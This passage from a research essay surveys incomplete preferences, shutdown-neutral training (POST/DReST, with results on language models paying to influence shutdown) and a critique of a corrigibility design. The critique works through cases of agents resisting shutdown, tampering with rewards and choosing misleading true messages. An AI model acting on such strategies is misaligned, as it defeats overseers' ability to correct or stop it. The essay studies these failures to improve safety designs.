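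X is at least as good as Y if and only if E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every u in 𝒰

The agent prefers one option to another only if all its utility functions agree. A vector utility without an aggregation rule is a special case in which each objective has one function and the agent's preferences follow Pareto dominance.

Suppose one function measures the money value of the egg and the album, and another measures their sentimental value. A is the egg, A-minus is the egg after paying a small fee, and B is the album.

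| Option | Money | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 |
| A-minus | 9 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 8 |

Both functions rank A above A-minus, but one ranks B first and the other ranks it last. The agent therefore has a preferential gap between B and each of the other two options.

Suppose the agent has the egg, and a trader offers to exchange it for the album. If the agent accepts, the trader will offer the egg back for the album and a small fee. The agent may accept the first trade, since it does not prefer the egg to the album, and may accept the second, since it does not prefer the album to the egg minus the fee. It then has the egg minus the fee, when it could have kept the egg without paying.

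However, the agent could refuse either trade without acting against its preferences, and if it stops after the first, the trader has only exchanged an album for an egg. Gustafsson therefore constructs a stronger scheme with four offers, which the agent knows in advance. A-minus-minus is the egg after a larger fee, and B-minus is the album after a fee.

1. Take A-minus and leave, or continue.
2. Take A-minus-minus and leave, or continue.
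3. Take B and leave, or continue.
4. Choose between A and B-minus.

He argues that a rational agent, as a precaution, does not continue if continuing might lead to something worse than the present offer and cannot lead to anything better. At the third offer, continuing might lead to B-minus, which is worse than B, or to A, which is not better than B, so the agent would take B. At the second offer, it has no preference between A-minus-minus and the path to B, so it might choose either. At the first offer, continuing might therefore lead to A-minus-minus, which is worse than A-minus, and cannot lead to anything better, so the agent takes A-minus and pays for an egg it could have kept.

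### Refusing what is worse than a past offer

Thornley replies that the agent can adopt a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. In the scheme with two trades, an agent that gives up A for B will then refuse A-minus. In the scheme with four offers, it will not take B-minus after turning down B, or A-minus-minus after turning down A-minus. Continuing past the first offer therefore leads to A or B, neither of which is worse than A-minus, so the agent has no reason to pay.

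The policy also never requires the agent to act against a preference, if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose it turns down A and then has to choose between X and Y. The policy could require it to act against its preference only by ruling out X, because X is worse than A, and leaving Y, which is worse than X. But then Y would also be worse than A, and an agent that foresaw its choices would never have turned down A to reach two worse options. Sami Petersen set out a formal version of such a rule in 2023. That year, Adam Bales also argued that the threat of exploitation does not show that advanced AI will maximise expected utility.

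Gustafsson considers a related reply, in which an agent keeps to a plan unless it prefers to abandon it. He accepts that this would defeat his argument if rationality required agents to behave this way, but he denies that it does. By the fourth offer, B is no longer available. He thinks only the remaining options should matter, and the agent does not prefer A to B-minus. In his view, an agent that rejects B-minus because B was once available is caring about a sunk cost.

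This disagreement matters less for AI than for the theory of rationality. Gustafsson wants to show that incomplete preferences are irrational, whereas the objection to multi-objective agents is a prediction that capable agents will not have such preferences because they would lose by them. An agent that can easily follow a policy that prevents the loss has no such reason to change, even if philosophers think the policy gives too much weight to the past. The agent does need to remember past offers so that it can compare new ones with them.

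Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so they would fail if completeness does. That is true of the versions of those axioms that expected utility theory needs. But Gustafsson's argument against reversals such as the care robot's does not assume completeness. In that reversal, a4 is better than a2, but the toss with a4 is worse than the toss with a2. An agent with gaps between some options can therefore still be vulnerable if it has such reversals between others.

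### The subagents debate

John Wentworth's 2019 post "Why Subagents?" instead compares an agent with incomplete preferences to a committee whose members each have their own utility function and a veto. The agent accepts a trade only if it strictly prefers the new option to what it has. It never gives up the egg for the album, so the two-trade scheme cannot start.

However, the rule can block a trade that would lead to an outcome every member prefers. Suppose the agent has the egg and can trade it for the album, then trade the album for the egg plus a dollar. The committee vetoes the first trade because the egg is worth more money than the album, so the agent never gets the extra dollar.

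In 2023, Wentworth and David Lorell argued against the earlier view in "Why Not Subagents?". They claimed that the members of such a committee have an incentive to make deals with one another, and that these deals lead the agent to behave as if its preferences were complete. In the egg and album example, suppose the agent is equally likely to start with A-minus and be offered B, or to start with B and be offered A. It has no preference in either case, so the committee refuses both trades, and the agent ends up with an equal chance of A-minus or B. A commitment to accept both trades would instead give it an equal chance of A or B.

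| Plan | Result | Average money | Average sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | A-minus or B, with equal chances | 7 | 5.5 |
| Accept both | B or A, with equal chances | 7.5 | 6 |

Both members gain from the commitment, because it replaces a chance of A-minus with an equal chance of A. But the agent now acts as if it preferred A to B and B to A-minus. An expected utility maximiser that averaged the two functions would do the same, since its utilities would be 7 for A, 6.5 for B and 6 for A-minus.

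Thornley responded that Wentworth and Lorell had considered only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, the short-sighted veto. An agent that looks ahead can compare the two whole plans and accept both trades, because doing so scores higher on all its utility functions. It doesn't have to rank the egg against the album.

If an agent has finitely many utility functions, knows the sequence of choices and may randomise, every undominated plan maximises some weighted sum of those functions. This is because the set of achievable expected utilities is convex, as in constrained MDPs. Within any one sequence, an agent with incomplete preferences that avoids dominated plans therefore looks like an expected utility maximiser. But the weights can change from one sequence to the next. For example, an agent that accepts both trades today may choose the album in a direct choice tomorrow, which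 equal weights would rule out.

How much the gaps persist depends on how far ahead the agent plans. One set of weights could account for everything the agent did if it treated its whole future as one sequence and committed to a plan at the outset, but no single set needs to if it handles tasks separately. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that designers could use the second approach to build tool-like systems with locally coherent preferences that no utility function represents.

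### Moral conflicts and uncertain objectives

Avoiding exploitation is one reason to give an agent complete preferences, but there may also be reasons not to. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not rank every pair of outcomes. Its examples include autonomous weapons and software that allocates doctors' time.

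His argument starts from impossibility theorems in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. The simplest he discusses comes from Gustaf Arrhenius, and figures make it easier to follow. Consider four populations:

1. A million people, each with a welfare of 100.
2. The same million at 101, plus an enormous number of people at 1, whose lives are barely worth living.
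3. As many people as in the second population, all at 2.
4. As many again, all at 3.

The second population seems no worse than the first, because the original people are better off and the added lives are worth living. The third seems at least as good as the second if the added group is large enough, because it removes the inequality and raises average welfare. The fourth is better than the third because everyone is better off. But many people also believe that a population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, with lives barely worth living, which would make the first at least as good as the fourth. No complete and transitive ranking can satisfy all four judgements, because they form a cycle.

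This problem affects non-linear aggregation rules as much as weighted sums, because both produce a complete ranking. Eckersley says that convex trade-offs and soft versions of maximin do not avoid it. Learning the objective from human feedback does not help either if the result is a complete ranking.

Eckersley suggests treating such theorems as evidence of uncertainty, which could take two forms. In one, a system leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. Eckersley proves that it must then leave at least two of the judgements in the circle undecided, because if only one were undecided, the others would settle it by transitivity.

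Alternatively, the system could assign probabilities to different rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one judgement in the circle, so the probabilities of the violations add up to at least 1. If the circle has n judgements, at least one of them is therefore violated with a probability of at least 1/n, which is 25 per cent in the example.

An agent with uncertain objectives still has to act. Eckersley lists options such as doing nothing, asking for human supervision, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better action, and admits that none is ideal. Some rules would bring back the money pump. Suppose four rankings are equally likely, and each violates a different judgement in the circle. Every judgement then has a 75 per cent chance of being right. A system that compared the four populations two at a time, and always chose the one more likely to be better, would cycle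 through all four. If it considered them all at once, each would have a 25 per cent chance of being best, and under a rule that requires a clear winner, it would ask for help.

A critic can also reject one of the four judgements. For example, some philosophers accept that a huge population with poor lives can be better than a small one with excellent lives. Eckersley calls it irresponsible to build such a choice into a machine while people disagree so much about it. This argument from caution would be weaker if people came to agree.

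He also conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower other agents, and that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not, unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. He proves neither conjecture, and incomplete preferences alone do not support the second. If every utility function in an agent's set assigns higher utility to having more power, the agent prefers more power, even if the functions rank the uses of that power very differently. Incomplete preferences can make an agent safer only if they leave the right options unranked.

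### Gaps between long and short lives

Thornley's shutdown proposal places the preferential gap between being shut down early and late. It responds to his own theorem, which Thorstad (2026) sets out in detail in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. The theorem states that, under six assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will reliably try to cause pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward.

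Only an agent with no preference between the two avoids both tendencies. Indifference would be fragile, because any small improvement to either prospect would create a preference, whereas a preferential gap can survive such changes. Thornley therefore suggests training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens to the agent until shutdown. For example, an agent that collects coins would prefer three coins to two in a long trajectory, but have no preference between either of these and one coin in a short trajectory, which is the same structure as A, A-minus and B.

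Suppose the agent can pay a coin to delay shutdown. For any given trajectory length, it ends up with more coins if it doesn't pay. If it judges its options separately for each length, it will not pay.

By Wentworth and Lorell's argument, this could fail because an agent that filled the gaps in its preferences might come to value one coin in a short trajectory at between two and three coins in a long one. It would then resist shutdown whenever it could get ten coins in a long trajectory.

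*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to train the gap directly. Its reward function, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), reduces the agent's reward when the agent repeatedly chooses trajectories of the same length. In a simplified example, an agent with no memory of earlier rounds plays two rounds. It can earn up to 1 in each by collecting coins, but only 0.9 in the second if it repeats the first round's length. Always choosing the long trajectory earns at most 1.9, while choosing between long and short at random earns up to 1.95 on average. The best policy therefore collects as many coins as possible at each length and randomises between lengths.

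The first experiments used small grid worlds that contained coins and, as *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* describes, a "shutdown-delay button" that made the round longer. The agents learned with a simple algorithm that stores its policy in a table. Thornley and his co-authors judged them on two measures. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that an agent collects, given the length of its trajectory. Neutrality is

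−Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

where P(l) is the probability that the agent's trajectory has length l. With two possible lengths, Neutrality is 1 if they are equally likely and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. The agents learned to do well on both measures.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural-network agents and language models. A post of the same name about the work reports that the DReST agents scored higher on Usefulness than agents with a more conventional reward, by 11 per cent under one learning algorithm and 18 per cent under another. The researchers also put two language models in a situation unlike their training, in which they could give something up to influence when shutdown occurred.

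| Measure | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The fall in the second row would be a near-complete success only if the model always gave its most likely answer. Developers usually let language models choose among answers according to their probabilities. Qwen would then still pay to influence shutdown about three times in ten, whereas an agent that fully followed the theory would never pay. The training therefore carries over only partly to a new situation.

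Thorstad mainly criticizes the method for imposing a high "safety tax", a loss of performance in return for safety. In one of his grid worlds, a round lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. A standard agent presses the button and collects both available coins. A DReST agent presses it only half the time, so if the short round yields one coin, the agent averages 1.5 coins instead of 2. Yet both agents have a perfect Usefulness score, because Usefulness is measured only against what was possible in the time each agent had.

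Thorstad compares this to an argument for not paying taxes. The argument is that you would have more money if you had not paid, whether or not you go to jail. It leaves out that paying makes jail less likely, and a DReST agent similarly ignores that pressing the button leads to a longer round with more coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that Usefulness differs from the ordinary idea of being useful.

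A DReST agent can collect fewer coins than the best agent by any margin, because the long round could offer any number of coins. But with two equally likely lengths, it still collects at least half as many as the best agent. With ten, it is guaranteed only a tenth as many.

Thorstad also doubts that the tax is necessary. Thornley's theorem assumes that an agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Thorstad adds a step to the model in which a person may first ask the agent to shut down. The request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and an agent that cares about human preferences has a reason not to defy it. He compares this to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to.

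Thornley has argued that it would be difficult to train agents to be averse to interfering with a shutdown button. Thorstad answers that designers would need to train this aversion only if agents were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning, and that no theorem shows they would be. But his alternative of asking the agent to stop works only if the agent already gives enough weight to what people want. Designers want a reliable shutdown button partly in case training fails to produce such an agent, since a request alone may not stop one that gives too little weight to what people want.

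## Ranked utilities for agents that accept shutdown

A designer can also try to make an agent accept shutdown by ranking deference to people above its task. An agent is corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five utilities in a fixed order of priority and proves several theorems about this design. Its formula is a weighted sum, although the design resembles the 2018 proposal applied to shutdown.

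### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied an agent that takes one action, observes whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then takes another. The programmers have a utility U_N for the agent's normal work, which may contain mistakes, and a utility U_S that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a single utility that meets five conditions:

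1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause others to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

The simplest combination gives the agent a fixed utility for shutting down after the button is pressed, but this runs into the problem of scale again. Suppose normal work is worth 10, the chance of a press is one half, and the agent can give up 1 unit of normal utility to change that chance. If shutting down is worth 4, leaving the chance alone has an expected utility of 7 and preventing the press has 9, so the agent prevents it. If shutting down is worth 20, leaving the chance alone has an expected utility of 15 and making sure of a press has 20, so the agent causes the press.

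Utility indifference compensates an agent for a press of its shutdown button with the utility it would have expected without a press, so changing the chance of a press does not in itself benefit the agent. Soares and colleagues found two faults in it. First, the agent can gain by arranging for the button to be pressed after a bad outcome. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected utility from watching the coin is 5. If it first builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected utility without a press is 10. The agent receives the same amount after a press, so it builds the arm. Second, the agent would spend no effort making a machine it controls, such as a crane, obey shutdown commands, because the compensation cancels any penalty for a crane that ignores them.

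They also rejected explicit penalties for deceiving people or blocking the button, because the agent would then look for ways to influence people that fall outside the definition of "deception". They compared such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

### Five utilities and their weights

Nayebi uses a version of the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. An assistant and a human each see part of the situation. The assistant sends a message, then acts at once (bypassing the switch), switches itself off, or waits for an answer. If it waits, the human either lets it act or turns it off. The table gives the five utilities with a set of example weights.

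| Utility | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| U₁, deference | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off | 10 |
| U₂, switch access | minus the change in the probability that the switch works | 7 |
| U₃, truthfulness | 1 if every message is true, otherwise −1 | 6 |
| U₄, low impact | minus the average change in a set of auxiliary goals, between −1 and 0 | 5 |
| U₅, task | between −B and B | 1 |

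The auxiliary goals in U₄ stand for things that people may want to do later, such as using the power supply. An action that leaves them all as achievable as before has no impact in this sense. The assistant maximises the expected value of

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

where the weights α decrease from first to last and satisfy three further conditions, or weight gaps:

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅ (W1)

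α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅ (W2)

α₄ > 2Bα₅/|c_min| (W3)

Here c_min is the smallest nonzero penalty that U₄ can give. If B is 1 and c_min is −0.5, the example weights pass, because 10 > 9.5, 6 > 3.5 and 5 > 4.

Each condition makes the gain from one kind of good behaviour larger than any loss it could cause. An assistant that waits instead of acting gains 20 points on deference and loses at most 12 on truthfulness, 5 on impact and 2 on the task, for a net gain of at least 1. The true margin is larger, because the assistant can send the same message either way. Replacing a false message with a true one, or with silence, gains 12 points and loses at most 7. Avoiding the smallest impact gains 2.5 points and loses at most 2.

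Switch access has no weight gap of its own. In the proof, Nayebi notes only that waiting doesn't disable the switch. The definitions in the July 2025 version make the switch count as working in every state, so U₂ is always zero. Nayebi corrects this in the published version of February 2026 by redefining the shutdown states.

Under these conditions, every optimal assistant waits, leaves the switch working, sends only true messages, has no impact on the auxiliary goals and, within those limits, does its task as well as possible (Theorem 1). The theorem covers a single round, so it leaves out the condition about building other agents. It holds no matter how sensibly the human decides, which is an advantage over designs in which the assistant waits only because it expects the human to know better. Garber and colleagues showed in 2025 that an assistant of that kind may become less willing to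 wait when the human has more information.

### Where the ranking gives way

The theorem's truthfulness result holds only if the assistant knows which messages are true. Suppose a hospital robot is 99 per cent sure that an instrument is sterile, and the nurse will approve its use only if the robot says it is sterile. Using a sterile instrument is worth 1, using a dirty one −1 and being switched off 0. There are no side effects. With the example weights, the robot's expected scores are as follows.

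| Message | Deference | Truthfulness | Task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It is sterile" | 10 | 5.88 | 0.98 | 16.86 |
| None | 10 | 6 | 0 | 16 |

The robot makes the claim, although it will be false one time in a hundred. The proof does not cover this case because it replaces a message only in situations where the message is false, and the robot cannot identify those situations. A strict ranking would keep the robot silent, but in the weighted sum a gain of 0.98 on the task outweighs a loss of 0.12 on truthfulness. Most hospitals would probably prefer the robot that speaks, so the weighted sum works better here than a strict ranking.

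The ban on an assistant causing its own shutdown has a different gap. Nayebi treats truthfulness and low impact together as meeting that condition, but a truthful, low-impact assistant can still score higher if the human refuses. Suppose an action is worth 1 and changes the auxiliary goals by 0.5, while being switched off is worth 0 and changes none of them. The assistant scores 10 + 6 − 2.5 + 1 = 14.5 if the human approves and 16 if the human switches it off. It will therefore choose whichever true message is most likely to get it switched off, perhaps one that dwells on a minor risk.

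If the action has no side effects and the task utility favours acting, the same assistant chooses the true message most likely to win approval. Nayebi's formula for the last step of the proof has it select messages this way. This is harmless if the task utility is right, but Soares and colleagues wanted a shutdown button because they assumed it might be wrong.

### What the reward for waiting does

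Much of the guarantee follows from the top term alone. Without the three middle utilities, waiting is worth at least 10 − 1 = 9 and anything else is worth at most −10 + 1 = −9, so the assistant still always waits. Under the rules of the game, once the assistant has waited and the human has chosen "off", the assistant is off and has no move that would disobey. The middle utilities affect what it says and which side effects it avoids, but not whether it asks permission.

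Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked whether an assistant that was unsure what people want would have its own reason to leave the switch alone. Nayebi instead rewards the agent for doing so. That is enough for a designer who only wants reliable deference, provided that the agent can recognise deference. In the game, waiting is one of three moves, but an agent that writes software or runs a laboratory has many ways to proceed without really asking, and someone has to define what counts as deferring. A similar difficulty in defining deception led Soares and colleagues to reject penalties.

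In the July version, Nayebi suggests estimating a language model's deference from the probability that it stops generating text. Nayebi is more cautious in the published version and writes that the results are not a ready-to-use solution for current language models.

### One number after all

U assigns a single real number to every possible history of the game, although the paper calls it "lexicographic". The terms for switch access and impact depend on the assistant's beliefs, but the history determines those beliefs once the assistant's initial beliefs and model of the world are fixed. The assistant is therefore an ordinary expected utility maximiser, unlike an agent with a true lexicographic order.

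This seems to contradict the paper's Proposition 1, which states that no single reward whose discounted sum an agent maximises can meet all five shutdown conditions across a certain class of environments. The class has three special features:

- switching off gives a reward of 0 forever;
- one action lets the agent tamper with its reward, after which every reward is a constant more than twice as large as any genuine one;
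- some catastrophic states give a positive reward.

The assumptions ensure that an agent that maximises such rewards will tamper with them and avoid being switched off. They exclude a reward that penalises catastrophes and make tampering yield more reward than any honest behaviour. In a talk on the paper, Nayebi (2026) described the result as basically a formal version of the paperclip maximiser, the thought experiment about a machine that sacrifices everything to make paperclips.

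The game in Theorem 1 has no tampering action. If it had one, and the assistant counted the altered reward as its own, the proof of Proposition 1 would also apply to the five-part sum. With the example weights, the sum never exceeds 17, so a constant reward above 34 would give the assistant, like any other agent, a reason to tamper. The new terms use more information than a reward for states and actions, since they depend on messages and changes in belief. But Nayebi extends the proposition to environments that depend on the whole history, so this extra information doesn't prevent the problem. The design succeeds because it rewards waiting directly, limits the task utility to B, and operates in a game with no tampering action.

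The published version acknowledges that the utilities are "linearly combined", and argues that the weight gaps avoid the impossibility by making the safety terms dominate. In the talk, Nayebi objected that earlier proposals reduce to single utilities, and that an unrestricted task reward can outweigh any finite penalty. The second objection is correct, and the bound B prevents this problem, but it would do so equally well for one utility with one large penalty. Keeping the five utilities separate may still help the designer, who can define and test each one individually.

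*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) had already described a safety layer that makes utility maximisers corrigible, and proved that it works in a large set of "non-hostile" universes, where nothing is strong enough to break the safety features. Nayebi claimed the first implementable framework for corrigibility in the July 2025 version of the paper, then narrowed the claim in the November revision to the first complete formal solution "in the off-switch game".

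### Learned utilities

A real system would have to learn the five utilities from data, and would make mistakes. Theorem 2 bounds the probability that the assistant fails to wait, lies or has an impact:

P(failure) ≤ C(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

Here ε_ctrl is how far the assistant's policy falls short of the best one, and ε_model is the largest error in the learned total. C depends on the margins by which the weights pass the three tests. The example weights have margins of 1, 5 and 0.5, so C is 1/1 + 1/5 + 1/0.5 = 3.2.

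Even an assistant that plans perfectly needs a model error below about 0.0008, on a total that runs from −29 to 17, to keep failures below 1 per cent. The theorem requires the error to be small in every possible history. The abstract describes learning each utility to a small mean-squared error, which is a weaker condition because a model can be accurate on average and still badly wrong in a rare situation. The theorem also relies on the assumption about truthfulness, so its bound does not cover the robot with the instrument.

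### Several rounds

Over many rounds, the reward for waiting gives the assistant a reason to stay switched on. Suppose a supervisor will turn the assistant off if it asks this time, but would approve everything later. This example leaves out the task and truthfulness, and assumes that the assistant scores 0 for deference while it is off, as the definition implies. If it asks, it gets 10 and nothing more. If it acts without asking, it loses at most 10 + 7 + 5 = 22, and can then collect 10 in every later round. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, those later rewards are worth about 90 in a long game, so the assistant acts without asking in order to avoid shutdown and collect the later rewards for deferring.

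Theorem 3 excludes such cases by requiring each margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest possible magnitude of a round's total. For the example weights, M is 29 and the smallest margin is 0.5, so γ must be below about 0.0085. The assistant must therefore give the next round less than a hundredth as much weight as the present one.

Nayebi states that larger weights allow γ up to 1/3 when c_min is −1 and, for higher γ, recommends clipping the rewards (capping their size). Both remedies achieve less than Nayebi suggests. The weights above α₄ must grow with it, and they increase M, which keeps γ below 0.1 whatever the weights. Clipping can't help once γ reaches 0.5. If no reward exceeds M in size, good behaviour in one round gains at most 2M, and the assistant can then lose at least as much in later rounds. A designer could instead have the assistant score the safety terms for the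 present round only, but that is a different objective from the one in the theorem, and its weights would have to outweigh all future task reward.

When the condition holds, the bound on failure grows in proportion to the errors but exponentially with the number of rounds. With the example weights and a γ of 0.008, the bound for three rounds is about 521,000 times the combined error.

The theorem also covers gradual loss of control, represented by a meter from 0 to 1. If no failure occurs, the probability that the meter rises above a level λ within T rounds is at most e^(−λ²/2T). For a level of 0.5 and ten rounds, this bound is 0.99, which is too weak to offer much reassurance. The proof also assumes that no move raises the expected reading more than doing nothing would, but none of the five utilities refers to the meter.

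The condition about building other agents holds under the assumption that every agent the assistant creates inherits its utilities. The published version adds a safeguard, an auxiliary goal that the assistant's utilities and weights stay unchanged. This safeguard weakens as the number of auxiliary goals grows, because U₄ averages over them. With two goals, a change to the utilities lowers the total utility by 2.5 points under the example weights, slightly more than the task could add. With ten goals, it lowers the total by only 0.5, so the designer would need a much larger α₄.

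### Whether people benefit

Corrigibility does not ensure that an agent does any good. Nayebi uses two examples to prove that being corrigible and benefiting people are independent properties. In the first, a corrigible assistant proposes an action worth −2, and a careless supervisor who approves everything lets it proceed, which is worse than switching the assistant off, worth −1. In the second, an assistant that is not corrigible bypasses its off switch and does something that benefits people.

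An assistant that always waits benefits people, meaning it is worth at least 0 to them on average, if two extra assumptions hold. Nayebi takes both from work by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt. The first is that the human turns the assistant off whenever acting looks worse than shutdown, given what the human knows. The second is that shutdown is worth at least 0 on average. The result follows because the human accepts only what looks at least as good as shutdown. It also holds with learned utilities if the errors are small enough. If the task is worth 0.5 on average when nothing fails, the example weights allow a combined error of about 0.10.

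The version for several rounds guarantees almost nothing. To give a useful guarantee, it requires the expected task utility to equal B, the maximum, in every safe situation, and even then it permits no error.

### Checking an agent that someone has altered

The theorems describe an assistant whose utilities are intact, so Nayebi also asks whether an inspector could check one that an attacker has modified. No program can determine, for every agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave. The proof uses an agent that runs an arbitrary computer program and misbehaves if and only if that program stops. An inspector that could always tell whether such an agent will ever misbehave could also tell whether any program will ever stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible. An inspector may still be able to prove that a particular, simply built agent is safe, because the result rules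 out only a universal test over unlimited time.

Nayebi claims that an efficient randomised test can decide whether the probability of misbehaviour within a limited number of steps is exactly zero. But the test in the proof runs the agent repeatedly and passes it if the estimated failure rate is below a quarter, so an agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten would normally pass. The test separates agents that fail often from agents that fail rarely. Finding rare failures takes far more runs, about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a thousand.

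## What designers can control and what they can still get wrong

When outcomes are certain, a designer can write a single utility function that makes the same choices as several utilities combined by a real-valued rule. Part of the case for separate utilities is therefore that a designer may find such an agent easier to instruct, adjust and question. Researchers have argued for these advantages more than they have tested them. The advantages also offer little protection against a harm that nobody thought to list.

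### Reusing a constraint

A limit on collisions is easier to state than a weight, and it is also easier to carry over to a new task. Suppose a warehouse robot maximises its task points minus 1,000 times the probability of a collision. A shortcut through a busy aisle gains 5 points but adds 0.01 to that probability, which subtracts 10, so the robot avoids the shortcut. The company then has the robot deliver urgent medicine, and a similar shortcut gains 50 points. The robot now takes it, although nobody has changed the safety term. The designer has to raise the weight above 5,000 to restore the old behaviour. Under a rule that puts a collision limit first, the size of the task reward makes no difference, so she can leave the limit unchanged. In the grid worlds of Smith and colleagues, rescaling the task reward barely affected the threshold rule.

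A robot given a new task can keep its definition of safety, but it may need new collision estimates, because the number of collisions that follow an action depends on what the robot does next. The old limit may also be wrong for the new surroundings. If no route through a crowded ward meets a limit meant for an empty warehouse, the robot will minimise collisions and ignore its deliveries. A collision count also does not show that the robot is carrying an infection between wards.

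### Learning many policies at once

A hospital may want a different trade-off after the robot has been trained. In multi-policy learning, the agent learns a set of policies that covers the trade-offs people might want, and someone selects one when the agent is in use. This relies on off-policy learning, in which an agent improves one policy with experience it gathered while following another. Each recorded step includes a reward for every objective, so the agent can evaluate the same step under many trade-offs.

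If the care robot has stored separate compliance and autonomy scores for its five actions, it can switch from a4 to a3 as soon as the hospital raises the required autonomy from 0.5 to 0.7. A robot that had learned only from the single utility 10 × min(autonomy, 0.5) + compliance would have only each action's combined score, from which it couldn't tell which actions meet the new requirement.

In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, a forum post about artificial general intelligence (AGI), Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley concede that a single-reward agent with a model of how its environment responds could still use that model after its reward changes, but they argue that it would need many observations of the new reward. That is true if the agent has to discover the reward by trial and error. If the designer can give it the new reward formula, and the model predicts autonomy and compliance,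 the agent can calculate a new policy without further experience. Multi-policy learning therefore helps most when the agent has no good model or when planning again would take too long.

In their reply to *Reward is enough*, Vamplew and colleagues make multi-policy learning part of a "review-and-adjust" cycle. The agent learns a set of policies, selects one and follows it, and an overseer reviews the result. If people want a different trade-off, the overseer selects another policy without retraining the agent. If the agent's estimates were wrong, it needs more training. If an objective was missing, the designers may have to change the system itself.

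They also want the agent to recognise when it faces an unfamiliar trade-off. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory. The system identifies it as an animal but has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, damage and production. It should ask a responsible person or, failing that, shut down safely. If the parrot flies straight into the production line, the system has to act at once and report its decision for review. To do this, the agent needs a reliable measure of its own uncertainty, which separate objectives do not provide by themselves.

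*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar agent that Harland and colleagues built. The agent learns a Pareto set of policies and watches a person's reaction after each action. If the person seems displeased, it apologises, updates its model of what the person wants and selects a policy that fits.

Learning many policies usually takes more computation than learning one, and the amount grows with the number of objectives. According to the 2024 overview, most algorithms are efficient only for a few objectives, and most studies use between two and four. An agent based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values would need ten, and an agent with one objective for each affected person could need thousands.

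### Language models with adjustable objectives

Training a separate large language model for every possible trade-off would be impractical. The overview describes a method by Alexandre Ramé and colleagues that starts with one pre-trained model and trains a copy of it for each objective. To serve a particular trade-off, they average the copies' parameters, the numbers that training adjusts:

θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + …

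Here θ₁ denotes the parameters of the copy trained for the first objective, and the weights λ add up to 1. Designers can change the trade-off by changing λ, without further training. Kaiwen Wang and colleagues instead train a model whose parameters depend on the chosen weights, and they demonstrated it on three qualities of text summaries. Other researchers have worked with helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, or with as many as 19 objectives, including honesty and verbosity.

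The weights in Ramé's formula apply to the models' parameters, so an even mixture of a helpful copy and a harmless copy may not behave halfway between them. A developer would have to test the mixtures she intends to offer. Vamplew and colleagues give no figures for how closely any of these models follow the requested trade-off.

Adjustable weights also create a new risk, because a user could set the weight on harmlessness to zero. To prevent this, a developer could set a minimum threshold for harmlessness and let users adjust only the weights on other objectives, such as humour and length.

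Ordinary language models often fail to notice that a request involves a trade-off. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* reports a pilot test of four models on 91 synthetic prompts that involved conflicting objectives, disagreement among the people affected or missing information. Of the 364 responses, 13.7 per cent were judged to handle the difficulty properly, and 27.2 per cent to handle it at least partly. In one type of failure, a model gave a precise date without settling the definition it depended on. The pilot was meant to illustrate a gap in evaluation, not to estimate how often models fail in use, and it did not test whether training on separate objectives would help.

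### Explaining a decision

A robot with separate estimates of travel time and collision risk can explain that it went left because that halved the chance of hitting someone, though it took a few seconds longer. If it has only one number for each route, it can report only that left scored higher. Separate estimates also let it answer "what if" questions, such as how much faster the other route would have to be for the robot to choose it. Vamplew and colleagues argue that such answers help people find out whether a bad result came from the wrong trade-off or from something else.

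However, a designer could get the same kind of explanation from an agent that maximises one utility by training separate predictors of travel time and collision risk alongside it. Whether the agent chooses by a vector or a single utility, the explanation covers only the listed objectives and is only as accurate as the estimates. Vamplew and colleagues also accept that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers or reason in ways they cannot follow. They claim only that several objectives would make it more transparent than one.

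### The "Reward is enough" exchange

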